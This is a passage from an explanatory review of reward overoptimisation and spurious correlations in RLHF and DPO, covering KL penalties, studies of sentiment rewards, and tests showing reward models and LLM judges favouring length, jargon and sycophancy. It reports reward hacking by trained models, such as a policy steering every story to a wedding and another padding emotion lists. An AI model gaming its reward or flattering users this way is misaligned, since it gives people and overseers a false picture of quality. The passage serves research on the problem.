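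Such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case quality could grow too. They are more pessimistic about systems that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. If errors are heavy-tailed, they expect quality in those systems to end up near its starting level. A light-tailed or bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. They prove that if the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, a weak enough KL penalty allows quality to rise without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, as it does when praise displaces content.

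### Small models trained on VADER's word values

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained language models on almost exactly the reward in the derivation. They gave three small models, Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, the openings of film reviews from the IMDb website to complete. The number in each name is the model's approximate size in millions of parameters. The reward was

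one fifth of the summed VADER values in the opening and the completion, limited to between −10 and 10.

The researchers added the limits because training collapsed when rewards could grow without bound. They trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how much each update changes the policy, and set the KL coefficient to 0.5. The reward used VADER's word values without its grammar rules.

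The experiment's stated aim was positive sentiment, but it did not separately measure whether the completions were good reviews. After training, the three models earned average rewards between 1.43 and 2.07, equivalent to about two or three uses of "great" per text and far below the upper limit, which takes 17 uses to reach.

Marks and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had learned the word values used to reward them. They examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. For each model, they selected the five layers that training had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to make those layers easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features.

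They then built sets of sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" to estimate how strongly the model responded to "great". They gave these distances a plus sign for positive words and a minus sign for negative words, then trained a linear regression, which they call a probe, to predict the signed distances from the activations. Finally, they compared the probe's predictions with VADER's values.

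They measured agreement between the two lists with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all word pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
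| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Regression with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

Only Pythia-160m's correlation is statistically significant, and it is small. Its tau of 0.093 means that, ignoring ties, the probe ordered about 55 per cent of word pairs the same way VADER does, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

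For GPT-Neo-125m, the probe estimated the value of "precious" as −0.81, while VADER's value is 2.7. It estimated "reluctantly" as 1.7 instead of −0.4, and "great" as 1.0 instead of 3.1. If these estimates are right, a policy can fail to learn even a fixed list of word values that its designers used as the reward.

Marks and colleagues caution that the probes may be at fault. A linear regression on five layers may be too weak to recover a precise value for each word, even from a model that had learned the list perfectly, and the probes' training data were highly imbalanced. In separate experiments, they trained models with DPO, either to be helpful and harmless or to be toxic. The probes for these models only had to distinguish positive from negative feedback, and they were at least 99.8 per cent accurate.

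Alternatively, the models may never have learned the finer differences. The probes made larger errors on words that the trained models rarely wrote, which fits this explanation. A reward for a whole text gives little information about the value of a word that rarely appears.

The accuracy on signs is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The signs of the distances came from VADER's labels, so the probe only had to find some difference between activations for positive and negative words. That difference may well have existed before training, and the baseline can't rule this out because it was a regression with random weights rather than a probe of the untrained models.

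The sign results are also hard to reconcile with the rankings. If a test set had equal numbers of positive and negative words, signs as accurate as Pythia-160m's would by themselves produce a tau of about 0.36. A very uneven mix of positive and negative words might explain the discrepancy.

The study therefore doesn't show how closely the policies matched their reward. It also didn't report how often they wrote "great" before and after training, so its results can't confirm the factor of 3.5.

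### Wedding parties and long lists of emotions

A better-known case of optimisation for positive wording comes from a post on an online forum for AI alignment researchers, not from a published study. According to the post, researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its completions ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition to the wedding was usually reasonable, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

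A comment on the post suggests that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The tilting formula makes this plausible. When β is small, a slightly higher reward makes a text much more likely, and opening sentences that can lead to a wedding also become more likely because of the later reward. If the reward model scores each text separately, it also doesn't penalise repetition across texts. However, the account gives no training settings or counts, so nobody can use it to check the formula.

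In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video clip, with no restriction on which words it could use. After reinforcement learning, the model produced long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

This happens because of how the reward is calculated. The reward groups word forms and synonyms, so that "happier" and "joyful" both count as "happy", and then groups them further using emotion wheels, which are diagrams that sort emotions into families. It removes duplicates and compares the resulting groups with those of the correct labels. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's groups that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct groups that the model named).

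Adding a synonym leaves this score unchanged, but adding a guess from another group can raise the expected score even if the guess is probably wrong. Suppose the correct groups are "happy" and "surprised" and the model has named only "happy". Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A correct second guess raises the F1 to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.5. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one in three.

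Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words than the correct answer contained. They tried three versions of the penalty. The table shows the formula for each, where n is the number of words the model listed and m is the number in the correct answer, with an example for n = 9 and m = 3.

| Penalty when n is larger than m | Factor for nine words against three | Score on the emotion test | Overlong lists |
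|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
| log m / log n | 0.50 | 68.05 | No |
| m / n | 0.33 | 67.79 | No |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.14 | 67.60 | No |

All three penalties ended the overlong lists and lowered the test score by less than one point. Lian and colleagues prefer the two milder ones because the strictest degraded the reward during training. The three penalties' scores differ little, with averages over three runs ranging from 67.74 to 68.05.

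Training improved the targeted skill: with the mildest penalty, the model's score on the open-ended emotion test rose from 62.52 before reinforcement learning to 68.05. But its scores fell slightly on all four tests of plain sentiment, including a drop from 81.30 to 79.39 on one. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model listing subtle emotions where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough. A habit that the reward encouraged on one task seems to have carried over to another and lowered scores there.

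In *AffectGPT-R1*, an earlier paper on the same method, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the KL penalty was holding back performance, so they removed it from the objective. The objective then no longer penalised drift from the starting model's shorter answers. They didn't compare list lengths with and without the penalty, so its removal may or may not have contributed to the problem.

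### When the true reward rises and then falls

Developers using a learned reward model want to know how much optimisation is too much. The classic experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score as the policies moved away from the starting model.

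The gold score first rose and then declined. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning is

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy reward model and on its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score is back at its starting level once d is e times as large, which corresponds to about 7.4 times as much KL divergence. Early in training the curve is close to a straight line in d, as in the normal model. The logarithm produces the later decline, which the normal model with independent errors lacks.

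Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the decline. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. The experiment also defines quality as the gold model's score, so it does not measure flaws that the gold model shares with its proxies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences between responses in place of a gold score. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula.

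Correcting the training objective for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and GPT-4's preferences, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. A strict KL limit may therefore fail to keep a policy away from surface features, because a policy that can change only a little may first change whatever is easiest.

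Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation for the fall. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so each policy is a point in a many-sided solid. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both.

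Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid, where it can't do more of one thing without doing less of another. It then has to move along the face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. A length limit on a review has a similar effect. Praise and content can both grow until the review is full, but after that, adding praise means cutting content.

The fall is common but not inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues tested many small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often a word count would fail.

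The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The developer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. As optimisation continues, each step of a given size brings a smaller gain in the proxy. The developer stops once the gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the magnitude of the proxy reward. Beyond that point, at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy would start to fall.

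In the experiments this rule prevented every fall, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any compatible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ with an expensive but reliable judge, such as a human expert. For a word count, that means having informed readers assess reviews much more effusive than those in the original data, because ordinary reviews do not show how quality changes once praise starts to displace content.

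## How training data make wording predict preference

VADER's word scores affect a policy only if a designer builds them into the reward. A reward model or a DPO policy starts without these scores and learns its weights from comparisons. Those weights can favour positive words even if no rater cared whether words were positive, and even if the model predicts quality on its training data as well as possible.

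### Predicting quality from a noisy reading

In a simple example, a model predicts the quality q of a review from two inputs. One is a noisy measurement of that quality, r = q + e, such as an imperfect check of the review against the test notes. The other is the amount of positive wording in the review, w. The quality q, the wording w and the noise e each have mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is independent of q and w, while w has a correlation of 0.6 with q. Adding positive words to a review does not improve its quality.

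The best linear prediction has the form a × r + b × w, and its error must be uncorrelated with both inputs. Since r has variance 2 and a covariance of 0.6 with w, this gives two equations:

2a + 0.6b = 1 and 0.6a + b = 0.6.

The solution is a = 0.64/1.64, or about 0.39, and b = 0.6/1.64, or about 0.37, so the words get almost as much weight as the reading. These weights are right for the training data because the wording contains information about quality that the noisy reading lacks. Using both inputs gives a mean squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the reading alone.

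The weight on the words, b, comes from noise in the reading. If the noise has variance s, then b = 0.6s / (0.64 + s). The weight is zero when the reading is perfect and 0.17 when s = 0.25, and it approaches 0.6 as the noise grows. It doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so a million more of the same kind would only make the estimate of the weight more precise.

These weights become unreliable when a developer applies them to reviews in which wording and quality are related differently. The last column of the table assumes normal distributions.

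| Correlation of wording with quality in the new reviews | Mean squared error | Chance of picking the better of two reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.66 | 70% |
| −0.6 | 0.93 | 61% |

A prediction from the reading alone has an error of 0.50 and picks the better review 75 per cent of the time in all three rows. Adding the words therefore improves the prediction a little in training, but worsens it by more once the correlation disappears. When the correlation reverses, the fitted prediction is hardly better than calling every review average, which has an error of 1. For example, if a review's quality is two standard deviations below average and its wording is two above, the prediction is −0.78 + 0.73 = −0.05 even when the reading is exactly right, so the model rates a very poor review as about average.

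### From single reviews to pairs

Preference training data record only which responses won and which lost, so there are no quality scores to predict. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what happens to the weights in that case. They describe each response by two kinds of features. Core features, which they call causal, make a response better, while spurious features are only correlated with better responses in the training data. In the kettle example, the number of facts a review gets right could be a core feature c, and its number of positive words a spurious feature s.

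Their policy is log-linear, so the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θc × c + θs × s). Real language models are not this simple, but the assumption reduces the question to two numbers, the weight the policy gives to facts and the weight it gives to words.

What matters in each pair is the winner-minus-loser difference, which is the winner's features minus the loser's. If the chosen review has three facts and four positive words, and the rejected one has one fact and one positive word, the difference is 2 for facts and 3 for words. Write these differences as Δc and Δs, and write θ̃ for the change in a weight from the starting model. The DPO loss for the pair is then

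−log σ(β × (θ̃c Δc + θ̃s Δs)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences. Setting β to 1 and the starting weights to zero turns it into the loss for a linear reward model, so the analysis covers RLHF as well as DPO.

The logistic function prevents an exact formula for the best weights. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that the quantity inside it stays close to zero, as it does while the policy is still near the starting model. The loss is then approximately quadratic. Let μc and μs be the average differences in facts and words, Vc and Vs the averages of their squares, and C the average of their product. The best weight on words is

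θ̃s = (2/β) × (Vc μs − C μc) / (Vc Vs − C²).

Moya and colleagues identify two channels in this result. Mean bias, the term with μs, arises because winners contain more positive words than losers on average. Leakage, the term with C, arises because pairs that differ in facts tend to differ in words too, so some of the weight meant for facts ends up on words. The table shows four cases in which β, Vc and Vs all equal 1 and the average lead in facts is 0.5.

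| Winners' average lead in words (μs) | Average product of the differences (C) | Weight on facts | Weight on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.56 | −0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Unexpectedly, the leakage term lowers the weight on words when good facts and positive words go together. If winners have no average lead in positive words, the weight is negative. Winners have more facts, and facts usually come with positive words, but here the winners have no more positive words than the losers, so the fit counts those words against a review. When the average lead in words is 0.3, the two channels cancel exactly.

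### The claim that more data does not help

Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is present, the weight on words is "generically" nonzero, even with unlimited data. This means the weight is zero only if the two terms cancel, which has probability zero if the averages are chosen at random.

They then split the policy's shortfall on new data into two parts. The estimation part comes from having a limited number of pairs, and it shrinks as the number grows. The shift part is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for the new one, and it stays the same however many training pairs there are. To first order, if the statistics of the core features don't change, the objective changes by

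(β/2) × θ̃s × (average lead in words in new pairs − average lead in words in training pairs).

Putting weight on words is harmless as long as the words keep the same relationship to preference. It can do damage if that relationship weakens or reverses. Moya and colleagues give the example of moving from a market where good hotels get long reviews to a region where the long reviews are complaints.

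*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* states in its plain-language summary that more training data does not fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes. This is too strong as a general statement about preference learning, because the two channels always cancel in an ordinary case.

Let raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge facts alone, so that review A beats review B with probability σ(k × (facts in A − facts in B)). For a small gap u = k × (facts in A − facts in B), the probability that A wins minus the probability that it loses is about u/2. Averaging over pairs gives μc ≈ (k/2) × Vc and μs ≈ (k/2) × C. The top of the formula becomes

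Vc × (k/2) × C − C × (k/2) × Vc = 0.

The third row of the table is this case with k = 1. Winners there have more positive words, but only as many more as their lead in facts explains, and the fit gives words no weight. With larger gaps, minimising the full logistic loss still gives words no weight. The model can represent the raters' own rule, so that rule has the lowest loss when there are unlimited pairs that vary enough to separate facts from words.

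The proof of the general result lets the averages take any values, but the averages constrain one another when raters judge only quality. The analysis assumes such raters, since one of its assumptions is that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious features change. *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), also assumes that preferences depend only on the core features, and repeats that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the reliance on spurious ones. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their theory depends only on the statistics of the differences and doesn't need Bradley–Terry raters. That is true, but it means that the weight on words has to come from some departure from the ideal case.

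### Departures that leave weight on the words

The most important departure is probably the one in the regression, where the model has only noisy measurements of quality. The same is true in a small neural network experiment by Moya and colleagues, where each response had a hidden quality, ten core features equal to that quality plus noise, ten spurious features and one shortcut feature. The noise in the core features had a scale of 1.0. The shortcut followed quality with a coefficient of 6.0 and a noise scale of only 0.15, so in training it was by far the clearest single measure of quality. A fixed random network mixed all the features before they reached the model.

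When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the trained model picked the better response only about 25 per cent of the time, and increasing the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000 left this figure roughly unchanged. But the labels came from the hidden quality, which the model saw only through noisy features, so the best predictor of those labels should put heavy weight on the shortcut.

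The hotel-choice experiment in the same paper uses hard labels, which means the better review always wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better review sometimes loses, and it loses more often when the gap between the two is small. Hard labels don't show how large each gap was, though they look more reliable.

In a small example, the better review in half of all pairs has one more fact and one more positive word than the worse one. In the other half, it has three more facts and the same number of positive words. Each fact is worth one point, and positive words are worth nothing. The table sets β to 1.

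| Labels | Method of fitting | Weight on facts | Weight on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Full logistic loss | 1 | 0 |
| Bradley–Terry | Approximation near the starting model | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Better review always wins | Approximation near the starting model | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Better review always wins | Full logistic loss with a loose cap on the size of the weights | Nearly equal to words | Nearly equal to facts |

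With Bradley–Terry labels, the better review loses 27 per cent of the pairs in which it leads by one fact and 5 per cent of those in which it leads by three. The model learns from these losses that a three-fact lead is worth three times as much as a one-fact lead, which leaves nothing for the words to explain.

The approximation loses some of this information. Near zero, the loss −log σ(z) is approximately (z − 2)²/8 plus a constant. If the better review always wins, the approximate loss is lowest when every winner leads by two points, however much better it was. With a weight of 0.67 per fact, a three-fact lead scores two points, but close pairs can reach two only if words make up the difference. In the second row, the approximation puts weight on words even though the full loss puts none. This error disappears when the features are normally distributed.

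With hard labels, no set of weights is best under the full loss, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. The fit therefore needs some other limit. In the example, this is a cap on the size of the weights, and it results in weight being split between facts and words. Words would get less weight if many pairs had a tiny lead in facts and an opposite lead in words, because weight on words would then cause some of those pairs to be ranked wrongly. Human labels are noisier than hard labels, although taking the majority vote of several raters reduces the difference.

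Penalties on large weights also shift weight from facts to words, even when the labels are ideal. Suppose the differences in facts and words within each pair have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the true weights are 1 for facts and 0 for words. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one. In the quadratic approximation, a penalty a tenth as strong as the curvature from the data gives weights of 0.87 and 0.07, and a penalty as strong as that curvature gives 0.45 and 0.16. Adding more pairs removes this effect only if the penalty becomes weaker relative to the average loss as the data grow.

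Stopping early also leaves weight on words. In the same example, with time t on a suitable scale, gradient descent with small steps moves the weight on words along the path

½ × (exp(−0.4t) − exp(−1.6t)).

The weight rises from zero to a peak of about 0.24, when the weight on facts is about 0.61, and then falls back towards zero. Moya and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they trained a linear model for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, with simulated raters who judged only core features. The total weight on spurious features overshot and then drifted down, but ended above the formula's prediction. They attribute the difference to the model leaving the region where their approximation holds. The run may also have stopped before the decline was complete.

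In the formula for the best weights, the KL coefficient β divides the weights on facts and words by the same number, so a stronger penalty doesn't change their ratio. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found, however, that models kept closer to their starting point relied more on length. If the linear theory is a fair guide, that result reflects incomplete fitting or limited capacity more than the penalty.

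One of the linear experiments is harder to interpret. Moya and colleagues trained on between 200 and 50,000 pairs with a spurious correlation of 0.75, and accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed levelled off just below chance. In the settings for this run, labels depend on core features alone, the ridge penalty is very small and the size of the weights is capped. If the spurious features had predicted the labels only through the core features, these settings could not have pushed accuracy below chance. Even a very tight cap would give spurious features at most 0.75 times the weight of core features, leaving 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.44 of the useful signal after the reversal. The spurious features therefore probably contained information about the labels that the core features lacked. That would fit the paper's general description of its linear data, in which preferences depend on the whole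 feature difference, including the spurious part.

The claim about data is true in a narrower form. More pairs from the same source will not remove the model's weight on wording if wording helps predict the labels even after accounting for the quality the model can detect, or if a fixed regularisation penalty or early stopping keeps the model from fully fitting the data. Both conditions probably hold for language models, since they judge facts imperfectly and developers rarely run preference training to convergence.

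### Why word counts come first

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model and every pair has the same influence. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average winner-minus-loser difference for its feature. The weight for a feature that differs slightly in nearly every pair can therefore change more than the weight for a feature that completely determines the winner in a few pairs.

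For example, suppose that in 5 per cent of pairs one response contains a factual error, and raters always choose the other. The average difference in accuracy between chosen and rejected responses is then 0.05. Suppose also that in 90 per cent of pairs one response has an extra positive word, and raters choose that response 60 per cent of the time. The average difference in word count is 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.18. The first step therefore moves the weight on words 3.6 times as far as it moves the weight on accuracy, even though accuracy predicts the raters' choice much more reliably in the pairs where it differs.

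Counting positive words is also simpler than checking a review against the test notes. Moya and colleagues cite research on classifiers which found that gradient descent fits easier features first, and that this can slow the learning of harder ones, an effect called gradient starvation.

In DPO, each pair influences the update in proportion to 1 − σ(z), where z is the preferred response's current lead over the rejected one. This influence is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.12 when z reaches 2. If positive words already give most preferred responses a large lead, those pairs contribute little to learning anything else. Pairs in which positive words put the rejected response ahead keep an influence above 0.5, so further training can still teach the model about accuracy. How much it learns from them depends on how many such pairs the data contain.

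### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations between wording and preference come from the raters. Moya and colleagues mention annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses when the content is equally good. This conflicts with their assumption that changing a spurious feature leaves preferences unchanged. If raters reward warmth for its own sake, this is reward misspecification, and more data from the same raters would not help, even without leakage or noise.

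The models that write the responses can also create correlations between wording and preference. Developers often generate both responses in a pair with language models, and each model uses some phrasings more than others do. If one model writes every winner and another writes every loser, any phrasing that distinguishes them predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with quality. With a larger pool of writers and an outside judge, the same model wins some pairs and loses others, and many of these phrasings stop predicting the label.

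*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared these two ways of building a dataset for DPO. It concludes from a theoretical analysis that spurious features are more likely to appear when the data come from few model pairs. In the experiments, reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy's implicit reward ranks the chosen response higher, differed by about 27 per cent between the two kinds of data. The researchers take this difference as evidence that pairs from only two models contain systematic signals beyond the intended preference, which they blame for reward hacking and weaker training results. However, the difference doesn't show what those signals are. Labels set by which model wrote each response could also be easier to learn because they are more consistent than a judge's choices.

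Narrow prompts create correlations even when the raters and writers do nothing wrong, as in the data that covered only decent kettles. Moya and colleagues give similar examples from other fields: correct code that happens to be verbose and safe answers that happen to be heavily hedged.

Circumstances at the time the data are collected can have the same effect. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that recommend products, with users' clicks in place of raters' choices. Its example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical supplies, fitness equipment and entertainment rose together. A model trained on data from that period might keep recommending medical supplies to people who like fitness equipment.

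Zhao and colleagues argue that if a feature of the circumstances is more common among chosen items than among rejected ones, DPO gives it a weight that grows during training. They bound the resulting error by a constant times this weight times the difference between the feature's distribution in training and in use. The kettle calculation shows that their condition, mean bias alone, isn't sufficient, because winners can have more positive words while the final weight on words is zero. However, they did measure amplification in practice. After DPO training, their model recommended popular items more often and rarely chosen items less often. Popularity, like positive wording, is a surface signal that often goes with quality but doesn't produce it.

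### Changing the strength of the correlation

Researchers have also built datasets with spurious correlations of a chosen strength, to see how much these correlations harm different training methods. One study compared DPO with two other methods under a weak correlation (10 per cent) and a strong one (90 per cent). The other methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from responses that people have individually marked as good or bad. The synthetic tasks involved mathematical reasoning, following instructions with constraints, and answering questions about a document.

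Models often, but not always, did worse with the stronger correlation. No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on some of the mathematical tasks, while supervised fine-tuning was more robust on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

This pattern is compatible with the calculations above, in which a correlation in the data sometimes leaves weight on a spurious feature and sometimes doesn't. A model may be able to judge the quality of a mathematical answer fairly clearly, so surface features would add less. Its judgement is probably noisier when the relevant fact is somewhere in a long document. Supervised fine-tuning has no losing responses to compare, so the two channels don't apply to it directly, though a model can still learn to copy whatever wording the examples share. The experiments did not isolate these explanations, and synthetic tasks can't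 show how strongly wording correlates with quality in preferences collected from people.

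## Reward models that pay for wording

These calculations explain why a reward model fitted to human comparisons might put weight on wording. To find out whether real reward models do, researchers have to change the wording of a response, keep its content the same and see whether the score changes. Checking that long or cheerful responses get high scores isn't enough, because those responses may also be better.

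### Rewriting answers to change one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had the language model GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite each answer to add the feature, for instance by replacing plain words with technical terms.

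A rewrite can also change things nobody asked for, such as the smoothness of the phrasing, and comparing it with the original would include those changes. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, this time to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Because GPT-4o produced both, most of the side effects of its rewriting should cancel out.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. The vagueness pairs dealt with research on language processing, so three of the paper's authors judged those. The team scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They recorded how often the models gave the higher score to the version with more of the feature. They also recorded how often a model's choice differed from the human majority, which they call miscalibration.

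| Feature | Reward models favoured the version with more of it | People favoured it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | – | Over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | – |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |

The figure for lists is probably the least concerning, although it looks the worst. People chose the version with lists about as often as the reward models did, and the models' choices usually matched theirs on individual pairs. The models seem to have learned a preference that people have. That preference may still be a poor guide to quality, since readers can like a list that leaves out the argument connecting its points.

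Jargon shows the opposite pattern. The reward models favoured it in slightly less than half of the pairs, while people favoured it in only a fifth. Choosing at random, with a 47.5 per cent chance of picking jargon, would produce disagreement with people in about 49 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people in more than 50 per cent, so their scores seem to have contained no useful information about which version people would choose.

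The rewrites didn't always keep the content fixed. In a published example about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer also recommends "at least 30 minutes daily", which the shorter one doesn't mention. Part of the preference for length may be a preference for added facts. Making an answer vaguer removes content, and the reward models' fault was failing to penalise that loss. For both length and vagueness, people judged the same pairs as the models, so the changes in content don't remove the disagreement between them.

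Many developers now ask a general language model to compare responses instead of training a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that role. These models favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people favoured it in about 50 per cent.

The training data partly explain the reward models' choices. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response had lists, raters chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20.9 per cent in the rewritten pairs. Raters' tastes may have differed between the two datasets, but jargon may also be a spurious feature that tends to accompany knowledgeable answers in ordinary data.

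Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices in the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's. That doesn't prove the imbalance in the training data caused the models' preferences. A lead of 54 to 46 is small, and winners can have more of a feature without the fit giving it any weight. The reward models also began as language models, which may already have favoured technical prose.

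Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the models with extra data. They selected training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. Further training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent and barely changed scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Only these two changes have 95 per cent confidence intervals that exclude zero. Miscalibration rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy, though both rises could be due to chance. In the new pairs, the added feature always appeared in the losing response, so the models learned to avoid it rather than ignore it. This is undesirable for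 lists, which people often prefer.

For length, the reward models chose the longer version 15 points less often after the correction, but miscalibration fell by only 3.4 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. A model can choose long answers as often as people do overall and still choose them for the wrong questions.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

The rewriting method covers only features that researchers think of testing. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) didn't choose features in advance. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores with two sentiment lists, AFINN-111 (which rates words from −5 to 5) and BING (which labels them positive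 or negative).

Positive words scored higher than negative ones, and in eight of the ten models the score rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words. Some details resemble VADER's rules for emphasis. One model with 3 billion parameters gave "love" 2.28 and "LOVE" 3.25, though a smaller model from the same developer scored "WONDER" slightly below "wonder".

A positive word is a sensible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so these results alone don't show a fault. Christian and colleagues therefore repeated the search with "worst" in place of "greatest", and negative words scored higher. So how these reward models score positive words depends on the question, whereas a lexicon count would have given each word the same value both times.

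Two other results look more like reward models assigning fixed values to words. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, which is hard to justify when neither is a better answer. The pattern could arise because positive words are common, so Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment.

| Question | Models with a significant bonus for common words | After controlling for sentiment |
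|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment accounts for most of the bonus in questions about the best thing, but none of it in questions about the worst. Christian and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the pretrained language models that developers turn into reward models, because pretrained models learn to predict common words.

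Some reward models also gave very low scores to the names of minority groups. When the researchers searched one model for the lowest-scoring short phrases, "Jews" appeared in answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question. They think safety training may be responsible, because these names appear disproportionately in the rejected responses in safety training data. If so, the names are spurious features like "sturdy" in the kettle reviews, except that they lower the score instead of raising it.

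The search also found that reward models favour different words. One model's top answer was "freedom", while another from the same developer favoured "love" and the rare word "sonder". When Christian and colleagues had the ten models rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts, the average Kendall's tau between two models was 0.55. The same policy could therefore develop different verbal habits depending on which reward model it is trained against.

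One-word answers are very different from what a policy writes in training, and wording can hardly be separated from content in a single word. Christian and colleagues also note that nobody knows how these scores interact with the KL penalty and the starting model during RLHF.

### Tone in whole responses

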